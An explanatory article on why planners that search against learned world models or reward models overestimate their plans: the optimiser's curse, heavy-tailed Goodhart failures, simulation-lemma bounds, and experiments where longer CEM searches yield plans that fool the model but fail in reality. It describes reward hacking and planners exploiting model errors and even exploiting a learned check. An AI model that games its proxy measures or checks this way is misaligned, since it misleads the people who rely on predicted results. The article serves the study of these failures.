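Suppose that every plan is actually worth 0 and that the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted score out of n, that score is the largest of n draws. Smith and Winkler put its average at 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the average is about 2.5 for 100 plans and about 3.2 for 1,000. Because the chosen plan is worth 0, its average predicted score is entirely overestimation. Yet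 a tester who picked plans at random and compared predictions with outcomes would find errors that average zero, however many plans the planner searches.

With normal errors the overestimate at least grows slowly. Searching ten billion plans raises it to about 6.4, only twice the figure for 1,000.

Errors that plans have in common do less damage. If the delivery robot's model misjudges the battery in the same way on every route, all the scores move together and the ranking stays the same. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The planner picks an overestimated option 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always match, in which case the chosen option is, on average, as good as estimated. Rollouts that begin with the same actions probably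 share some of their errors too, so a planner that compares a million of them has far fewer than a million independent chances to pick an overestimated plan.

### When selection still helps

Equal true values are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the plans. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with evenly spaced values, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When the values are 1 apart, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are 3 apart, it finds the best option 98 percent of the time, and the disappointment is 0.07. (These disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the original paper, which had given the first of them as 0.22.)

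A planner usually has many plans to choose from, and some are much better than others. Suppose the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the errors. On average, any plan's true value is then half its predicted score.

| Plans searched | Winner's predicted score if all plans are worth 0 | Winner's predicted score if true values vary | Winner's true value if true values vary |
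|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In this setting, searching more plans makes the chosen plan better but its prediction less accurate. More search therefore helps someone who only wants a good plan but hurts anyone who relies on the prediction, for example to decide whether a plan is safe enough to carry out.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. In the example above, halving every score would make the predictions right on average without changing the choice. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. If the model scores a familiar route at 1.5 with an error variance of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one at 2.0 with an error variance of 1, the corrected scores are about 1.4 and 1.0, so the planner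 would choose the familiar route instead.

This removes the curse if the analyst has the right distributions for the true values and the errors, but Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get them. Getting the error distribution is a serious problem for a learned world model, because its developers know least about its errors in situations their data don't cover.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The examples so far assume normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. A world model that is nearly always right but occasionally predicts an enormous reward that doesn't exist might have errors like this. Heavy tails greatly raise the winning score, which is the maximum of a sample. According to a page from San José State University, the expected maximum grows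 roughly with the logarithm of the sample size for normal draws, but almost in proportion to the sample size for a heavy-tailed distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In one of the paper's models, each plan has a true value V and an independent error X, and the search keeps only plans whose score V + X is above a threshold. The paper works out what happens to the average V of the surviving plans as the threshold rises.

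A plan's score is its true value V plus an error X. If V and X are both standard normal, a plan that scores 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as a true value of 0 and an error of 10, so it is probably very good. If V is still normal but the density of large errors falls only as 1/x³, the second combination is more than 30,000 times as likely as the first, and the high score is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

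Kwa and colleagues prove versions of both results. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected plans returns to the average over all plans. Very strong selection then does no better than picking a plan at random, although the predicted score keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse outcome, in which power-law errors can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal, so that more optimisation does harm.

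Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety if they depend on the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and the model scores every plan perfectly unless its true value lies between −1 and 1. For those mediocre plans, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. But a mediocre plan with an error of about 9 is much more common than a plan truly worth 10, so nearly all the plans with the highest scores are mediocre. Their average true value therefore stays low, however high the scores.

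Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on true value. They examined two reward models, networks that score language models' answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that optimising hard against small reward models made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. They did not test world models, but the same thing could easily happen with a world model if its largest errors occur in strange situations that are also dangerous.

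*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the optimiser's curse, in which the planner selects for noise in a measure that works equally well everywhere, from what it calls *extremal Goodhart*. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range where the measure works, and the failure is harder to anticipate than the optimiser's curse.

### How errors build up over a rollout

A world model makes a prediction at every step, so the error in a plan's score depends on the errors at each step. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds this total error, measured as the difference between the return a policy earns in reality and the return the model predicts for it.

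Let δ be the model's largest error about the next state, over all states and actions. The measure of error is *total variation distance*, the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. If the model gives a blocked corridor a 1 percent chance and the true chance is 10 percent, the error is 0.09. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and that the model gets the rewards right. Then, for every policy,

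|true return − predicted return| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears squared because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to make mistakes and gives each mistake more later steps to affect. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and no policy can have a return above 100. The lemma then guarantees almost nothing, since it allows an error of 99 when δ is 0.01 and 198 when δ is 0.02.

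Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the slack comes from. The usual proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. This share is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, or about 37 percent after 100 steps when δ is 0.01. Their bound is

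|true return − predicted return| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For the same example, the bound is about 50 instead of 99. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the error reaches this one in a case with two worlds. The first world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second is the same except that at each step the robot has a probability δ of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. If the model describes the first world and the robot is in the second, the model predicts a return of 100 when the true return is 50, even though it is 99 percent right about each step.

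These bounds concern one policy, but a planner chooses among many. Write J for true return and Ĵ for predicted return. Let π\* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one that is best according to the model. Lobel and Parr show that

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the best policy. The second is the amount by which it overestimates the value of the chosen policy, which is the disappointment that Smith and Winkler studied. Neither can exceed the bound, so the chosen policy's true value is at most twice the bound below that of the best policy.

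### Average error and worst-case error

The δ in these formulas is the model's largest error anywhere, including in states that nobody has observed. Testing usually measures the average error on recorded data.

Suppose the corridor accounts for 2 of every 100 trips in the porters' logs. The model is exactly right about the courtyard and off by 0.09 about the corridor, so its average error over the porters' trips is only 0.0018. If the planner then sends the robot down the corridor every time, the average error over the robot's trips is 0.09, fifty times as large. If a policy visits a situation fifty times as often as the data did, the model's error there counts fifty times as much. If the data never include a situation, the average error over the data puts no limit on the error there.

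Some versions of the simulation lemma use averages, but they need other information as well. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one that uses the average error over the training data. It adds a second term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data, and this term is large for a robot that abandons the porters' route. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives another, in which the average covers the states and actions that the new policy would encounter in reality. This is the right average for judging the planner's choice, but the hospital would need data on corridor trips to estimate it. If retraining made the planner switch to a third route, the hospital would need data on that route too.

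### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The simulation lemma limits the size of errors, but a planner can choose well with a very inaccurate model if the errors leave the ranking of plans unchanged. A model that underrated every route by 0.3 would fail any test of accuracy and still send the robot the right way. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University therefore define model exploitation by ranking. A model is *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies and a reward function, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

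J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The delivery robot's model meets this definition because it ranks the corridor above the courtyard, reversing their true order. The courtyard is actually worth 0.84 and the corridor 0.77, but the model predicts 0.84 and 0.85. The definition requires only that such a reversed pair exists, whether or not any planner's search would ever choose the worse member.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it slightly. A model's ranking of the policies by return either matches the true ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair. The only exceptions are when all the policies have the same return in the model or all have the same return in reality.

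Much of this follows from what it means for two rankings to differ. Normally, they put some pair of policies in opposite orders. They could also differ only in their ties, if the model ranks two policies equally when one is actually better, but the theorem rules this out. The theorem still allows harmless errors, such as when a value-equivalent model mispredicts the future but gives every policy its correct return.

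### The gradient argument

The proof shows why harmless errors are unusual. Designers can adjust a policy's action probabilities continuously. Suppose that, near the robot's current policy, making it one percentage point more likely to charge before a trip adds 0.003 to the true return, and making it one point more likely to slow down at corners adds 0.001. The model swaps these two figures, so it correctly predicts that both changes help and is wrong only about how much.

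If the robot becomes one percentage point more likely to slow down and one point less likely to charge, the predicted return rises by 0.002 but the true return falls by 0.002. The policies before and after this change are a reversed pair.

The *gradient* of the return lists its rate of change with respect to each probability that can vary. Whenever the true and predicted gradients point in different directions, some small change in these probabilities raises one return and lowers the other, as in this example. To avoid reversals, a model must therefore correctly predict the relative value of every possible change at every policy in the open set.

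The researchers prove that the two rankings are identical if the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so gradients that line up in a small region line up everywhere. The proof then connects two policies with equal true returns by a path along which the true return stays constant. Because the gradients line up, the predicted return also stays constant along this path, so the two policies have equal predicted returns. A further step shows that a higher true return always goes with a higher predicted one.

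Reversals can matter even among the good policies that a good planner considers. The theorem also covers the set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best. That set contains an open set, because sufficiently small changes to a nearly optimal policy keep it inside the margin. The same reasoning covers nearly deterministic policies.

The harm a reversal can do depends on whether "nearly optimal" refers to true or predicted return. Among policies whose true return is within 0.01 of the best, a reversal can lower the true return by at most 0.01. But designers who have only the model can't identify those policies. They can find the policies whose predicted return is within 0.01 of the best predicted return, but the true returns of those policies may be far apart, as the corridor and the courtyard show.

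The theorem does not cover a planner that compares a finite list of policies, because a finite list contains no open set. The researchers found no general condition for when a finite list is free of reversals, and they doubt that a simple one exists.

### The relation to reward hacking

The definition of exploitation follows Skalse and colleagues' earlier definition of *reward hacking*, in which the dynamics are the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The gradient argument needs only two ways of assigning returns to policies, so it covers both problems. Their result that imperfect rewards are hackable on large sets of policies therefore follows as a special case.

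The two problems are asymmetric, however. A wrong reward, even with a perfect model, can produce any reversal that a wrong model can. One such reward assigns to each action in each state the difference between how often the two reversed policies take that action there. For the robot, this reward would be positive for whatever the corridor policy does more often than the courtyard policy, so even a planner with perfect forecasts would rank the corridor higher.

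The converse is false. Suppose one reward function rewards a robot for sounding its horn and another rewards it for flashing its lights, wherever it is. The first ranks a robot that always honks above one that always flashes, and the second ranks them the other way around. No error about the dynamics could cause this disagreement, because the rewards don't depend on where the actions lead.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies and under mild conditions, there is always a reward that ties some pairs of policies the true reward separates but reverses none. The Edinburgh and Stanford researchers show that the same conditions do not guarantee a model with this property. Their counterexample has three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. Nobody could exploit a model there, so the example shows only that the guarantee for rewards does not extend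 to models.

### The safe horizon

Because the definition counts reversals of any size, it makes a model with trivial faults exploitable along with a dangerous one. The researchers therefore add a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has a true gap and an opposite predicted gap that are both larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a worst-case error of δ, this cannot happen on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

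H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

This *safe horizon* follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If both gaps exceed ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. H is the horizon at which the bound on a single error equals ε, so no error can exceed ε at shorter horizons.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold. The paper also gives a rougher rule, that the horizon should be shorter than √(ε/δ), which sets limits of 10 and 100 steps for the same cases.

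No guarantee that depends only on δ can be tighter than this formula, but the actual reversals for a particular model may be much smaller than it allows. The researchers checked this in small examples with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. In one exploitable example, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the formula allowed 8.79. In another, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the formula allowed 8.52. The model with the larger worst-case error had the smaller reversal, so δ by itself is a poor guide to how exploitable a model is.

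The tolerance limits only the smaller of the two gaps, so a near-tie in the model can still come with a larger real loss. The robot's model prefers the corridor by about 0.01, but taking it loses about 0.07, and this pair does not count as a reversal at a tolerance of 0.02. Lobel and Parr's result does limit that loss to 2ε at the safe horizon. With a tolerance of 1 and a horizon of 11, the planner could lose up to 2 out of a maximum return of 11.

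Designers can shorten the horizon by lowering γ, and the researchers cite earlier work that recommends this when data are scarce. But lowering γ also changes the objective. At a horizon of 11 steps, γ is about 0.91, and the two extra steps through the courtyard reduce that route's return by about 17 percent. The corridor would then be the better route even with its true 10 percent chance of a blockage. The model and reality would agree on the better route only because the new objective gives more weight to speed, and the robot would still get stuck behind trolleys on a tenth of its trips.

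The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that sees the full state. A robot with cameras and continuous motor commands violates both assumptions, and the researchers leave these cases to future work.

They also don't prove that a given planner will find a reversal. In the example with charging and slowing down, a learning algorithm that followed the model's gradient would raise the chance of slowing down by three points for every point it added to the chance of charging, rather than swap one for the other. The true return would rise by 0.006, so the algorithm would improve the policy even though the reversed pair exists. Whether it would keep doing so with a longer search depends on where the model's errors are, which has to be tested by experiment.

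## What happens when planners search longer against a learned model

*Latent-space planners* make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of longer search. Engineers train a world model on recordings without a specified task, freeze it, and only then give a planner a goal. Neither the goal nor the planner has influenced the model, so a researcher can lengthen the search without changing the model.

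### Training without a task

In these systems, an encoder network turns each camera image into a *latent state*, a long list of numbers, and the world model predicts latent states instead of images. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, as its encoder and keeps it fixed. The encoder describes each of 196 patches of an image with 384 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the last few latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the encoding of the actual next image. The training recordings contain no rewards. For the Wall task, where a dot must pass through a door from one room to another, they consist of 1,920 trajectories of random movement.

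The objective arrives afterwards, as a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_g, and the cost of a sequence of T actions is the squared distance from there to the last predicted state:

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

The predictor did well on the usual tests. Zhou and colleagues turned its forecasts for Wall back into images, which scored 0.997 for structural similarity to the true images, where 1 means identical. The whole system reached 96 percent of its goals on Wall and 90 percent on PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block into position. As the PushT recordings grew from 200 trajectories to 18,500, the forecasts became more accurate and the success rate rose from 8 to 92 percent.

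In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and the predictor together. An encoder can make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, so they added a second loss term that pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution. The resulting model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did worse than the methods it was compared with on TwoRoom, the simplest of its four tasks, although a linear readout could recover the agent's position from its latent states almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in the dynamics or the planning procedure, not the encoder.

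*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same design to real robot arms with a model called V-JEPA 2-AC. The researchers trained its predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, then used it in two laboratories that do not appear in the video. Given pictures of two intermediate steps and the final goal, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent. The researchers limited each planned movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, the predicted cost was lowest for a movement only about half as large as the correct one. The arm still came within 4 centimetres of its targets because the system took a new image and planned again after every action.

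### The cross-entropy method

All three systems search with the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM, which narrows a random search round by round. In a typical set-up, a plan has 25 actions and the search runs as follows.

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, at first with mean 0 and variance 1 for every action.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its cost.
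4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the *elites*.
5. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites.
6. Go back to step 2. After 30 iterations, output the mean as the plan.

Suppose a robot only has to choose how far to roll, and the goal is 1 metre ahead. The planner first draws 300 distances scattered around zero. The 30 with predicted end points closest to the goal are near 1 metre, so the planner draws the next 300 from around there, and after a few rounds the draws cluster tightly at 1 metre. But if the model wrongly predicts that the robot covers only half of each commanded distance, the draws cluster just as tightly at 2 metres, and the robot overshoots by a metre.

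Maes and colleagues point out that CEM may not find the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and that it performs poorly when it must choose many actions. Most systems therefore plan only a short way ahead and then replan from a new image, a method called *model predictive control*. A related planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages all the candidate plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.

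### More iterations, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on the published DINO-WM and LeWM models with 300 candidates per iteration. They executed the plan from every iteration in the simulator, rather than only the last plan as is usual, and started from the same point each time. They then compared each plan's predicted cost with its *true cost*, the same distance computed from the simulator's final image.

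On 148 Wall problems, DINO-WM's success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 search iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost began to rise after iteration 11. LeWM showed a weaker version of this pattern over 30 iterations, with its success rate falling from 68 to 64 percent on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRoom. Tripling the number of candidates per iteration brought no significant gain.

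Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, such as a pattern of coloured blocks adjusted until an image classifier labels it a cat.

They also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. On Wall, the share was about 85 percent at iteration 10 but only 44 percent at iteration 20. It probably fell because later candidates resemble each other, so the differences in their predicted costs come mostly from the model's errors, an instance of the optimiser's curse.

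Tian and colleagues compared planners by their *adversarial rate*, which is the share of problems that the final plan failed, out of those that the plan from at least one iteration solved. They computed it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and the models include JEPA-WM, a third published latent model. The last column gives the results of a repair, the round-trip check.

| Model and task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Final success | Final success with check |
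|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
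| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 (8%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 (7%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 (7%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 (6%) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 (0%) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

For MPPI, the success rates refer to a sampled plan and the counts to the mean plan, so the two differ slightly.

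The adversarial rate is a rather severe measure, because a planner that produces 30 plans has 30 chances to solve a problem by luck and then replace the working plan with one that fails. But luck is unlikely to explain the rate fully. On all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where the comparison was possible, the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that worked.

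### The combinations that lost little or nothing

In six of the thirteen combinations, the planner's final plans still solved at least 92 percent of the problems it had solved during the search. DINO-WM lost none of its solved problems on PushT, where its final plans solved 92 percent of all problems, or on PointMaze, where they solved every one. With about 50 problems in each task, the true loss rate on these two could still be as high as roughly 6 percent, but not close to the rate on Wall.

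A planner can search extensively against a learned model, without outside correction, and still find a plan that works. DINO-WM learned both PointMaze and Wall from about 2,000 random trajectories and used CEM to plan in both, so neither the amount of data nor the planner explains the difference between them. The tasks differed in the model's errors and in whether the search could reach them.

Average accuracy was a poor guide to the adversarial rate. Tian and colleagues re-estimated some internal statistics of the LeWM model for TwoRoom, which cut its prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012. CEM's adversarial rate still rose slightly, from 7 to 10 percent, and its success rate stayed about the same.

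Replanning can hide the problem. The published procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again if it has not reached the goal. With this procedure, CEM reached 88 percent success by its second plan. Replanning is a remedy only where a failed attempt does no harm.

### Wrong position labels

The results on Wall come from a mismatch in the published data. DINO-WM receives the agent's recorded position along with the image. In the images the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded position changes by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and the planner chose actions that were too large.

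When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39 to 82 percent and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent. The same fine-tuning with the original labels reached only 42 percent success on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the extra training.

The most dramatic curve in the study is therefore less representative than it first appears. Four of the seven combinations with high loss rates involve Wall, but faulty Wall labels cannot explain why LeWM lost 16 to 47 percent of its solved problems on Cube and Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. Ordinary validation misses this kind of mistake. The model's error on held-back data looked normal because that data contained the same wrong positions, and comparing predicted and real images could not have revealed an error in the stored position.

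### Looking for signs in the prediction

An operator could reject adversarial plans if the model's own output revealed them. On problems that CEM had solved at some point, Tian and colleagues tested how well several warning scores separated later plans that still worked from those that had turned adversarial. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, where random guessing gives 0.5.

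The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. These scores do badly because the planner has already optimised the predicted ending to look like the goal, and such an ending looks ordinary whether or not the prediction is true.

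Scores based on the actions did a little better on Wall, up to 0.63, because the adversarial plans used unusually large movements. Limiting every action to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube, where only 3 percent of actions left that range, the limit did not change the rate, so the planner must have been combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts.

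### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' repair is to check whether a plan's actions agree with the states they supposedly lead to, a check that has no counterpart for images. They train a small *inverse-dynamics* network on real recordings to estimate the action that led from one state to the next. They then apply it to the predicted states of each candidate plan and penalise candidates whose planned actions differ from the estimates.

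These models predict one state for each block of five actions. A dot that moves right by 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1 units ends where it would have ended with 0, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so no network could recover the individual steps from the two end points. The check therefore compares only the sum of each block. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly but did no better on single actions than guessing their average.

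For a plan a with H blocks, let s(aₜ) be the sum of the planned actions in block t, and g the inverse-dynamics network. The mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖ g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ) ‖²

and the planner now minimises

predicted cost + β · (σ_c / σ_r) · r(a)

Here σ_c and σ_r, the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch over the current candidates, put the two quantities on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The check can work without identifying every adversarial plan, as long as it gives adversarial plans a larger mismatch than working ones, by enough to offset the lower cost the model wrongly predicts for them.

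The method raised success rates in all seven combinations with high loss rates, and the increase was statistically significant in five. With CEM on Wall, it raised success from 39 to 76 percent without corrected labels. With replanning, it raised success on Cube from 70 to 81 percent but made almost no difference on Wall, where short searches and second attempts already worked. It adds at most about 3 percent to planning time and doesn't require retraining the world model.

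The check brought no significant gain in the other six combinations, and success was lower with it in five of them. For JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues advise against adding the check to such planners, so someone first has to execute plans and measure the adversarial rate. About 50 problems were enough for this in their simulators.

The check is also a learned network that the planner optimises against, so a long enough search might exploit its errors too. This may have happened on Wall, where success with the check fell from about 76 percent after 30 iterations to 65 percent after 60. The extra iterations caused no comparable drop on Cube or TwoRoom.

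Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, apply a similar idea earlier, while training the world model. They train it so that a network can recover the action from consecutive latent states, and so that those states also match the robot's physical position and motion. Their model reached 100 percent on TwoRoom, 98 percent on PushT and 87 percent on Cube. They did not test how it performs as the planner searches longer.

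### Retraining on what the planner finds

Another approach is to train the model on cases it predicts badly. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this with DINO-WM. In *online world modelling*, the planner makes a plan, the simulator executes it, and the model trains on the resulting states. *Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the algorithm finds the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite that change.

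They were mainly interested in a gradient-based planner, which calculates how the predicted cost would change with each action and adjusts all the actions accordingly. It takes about a tenth as long as CEM but had performed much worse. The table gives the success rate, in percent, when the agent executes a single plan.

| Planner and model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, original model | 54 | 24 | 10 |
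| Gradient planner, online retraining | 52 | 14 | 18 |
| Gradient planner, adversarial training | 82 | 70 | 34 |
| CEM, original model | 78 | 90 | 32 |
| CEM, online retraining | 90 | 62 | 54 |
| CEM, adversarial training | 94 | 88 | 30 |

Retraining the model on the planner's own trajectories gave mixed results. It made the model more accurate on the trajectories the planner chose. On PushT, the original model had larger errors on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, and the retrained model did not, but the gradient planner solved no more problems. With replanning, the gradient planner improved on PointMaze but not on the other two tasks. This may be because the retrained model has new errors and the planner's search leads to those instead. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the better results of adversarial training to a smoother relation between actions and predicted cost, which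 leaves fewer places for the gradient planner to get stuck.

The 32 percent figure for CEM on Wall is their own measurement, and they could not reproduce the 74 percent in Zhou and colleagues' paper. They ran CEM for 30 iterations. Tian and colleagues later measured 39 percent with the same number of iterations, so searching too long may explain part of the gap. The wrong labels may also explain why adversarial training did not help CEM on Wall, since that method still uses the recorded states as targets. Online retraining, which takes new states from the simulator, did help.

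### Bad scores and forgotten obstacles

Some plans fail for reasons that a shorter search would not fix. One is where in the rollout the planner computes the cost. If an agent plans 5 steps, executes 2 and replans, the planner usually scores the predicted state after step 5, even though the agent will replace the plan after step 2. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) found that this mismatch alone can make models like LeWM look bad. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps repaired performance on PushT and TwoRoom.

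It was not enough for a harder version of TwoRoom, in which the agent must first move away from the goal to reach a distant door. The best planner with a single latent score succeeded in 26.5 percent of cases. Planners that chose waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 79 to 93 percent.

The same difficulty appears on real hardware in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026). When a cup blocked a drawer, V-JEPA 2-AC opened the drawer in 3 of 20 trials, because moving the cup does not bring the latent state closer to the goal picture. Another planner started from the same world model but had learned from practice which intermediate goals it could reach. It moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. In both studies, accurate forecasts would not have prevented the failures, because the planner was minimising a distance that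 was a poor measure of progress.

The opposite can also happen, when a forecast loses information the planner needs. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, also from ICML 2026, Kwon, Delavari and Nam studied a world model that plans in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a simple classifier to detect obstacles from the model's internal state. It scored 0.85 (0.5 is chance) on states from real observations, but its score fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps of imagined states. The encoder had captured the obstacle, but the dynamics model gradually lost that information. Without obstacle coordinates supplied directly by the simulator, the car avoided no obstacles. Disagreement within an ensemble of models, a common warning signal, was at chance level (0.52). Kwon and colleagues trained only one model from one random seed, so it is unclear how common this is.

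### Evaluating policies that nobody optimised against the model

World models look considerably more trustworthy when the actions are chosen without using them. Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow and expensive, so several groups run it inside a video world model and count how often it appears to succeed. The policies are trained separately and haven't been selected for scoring well in that model. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a world model used this way should preserve the real ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks.

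The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which is 1 when the two rates, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six general-purpose robot policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. The world model generated a video from the first image and the policy's action sequence, and the language model GPT-5 judged success from the video. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real trials for a variety of policies that interacted with its model. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but with results from a conventional simulator rather than real trials, and for successive versions of a single policy on one lifting task.

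Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If a model overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) therefore recommends these evaluations for ranking policies, while noting that predicted and real rates do not always match. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved rankings and imitated arm movements well but had trouble with contact between the arm and objects.

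The errors also tend to be optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models made tasks easier for the policies than they really were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a simulator as the reference, earlier world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. They overestimated weak policies more than strong ones. On the line fitted to their results, a policy with a true success rate of 10 percent appears to succeed about 18 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 90 percent appears to succeed about 91 percent of the time. Further training on the effects of alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

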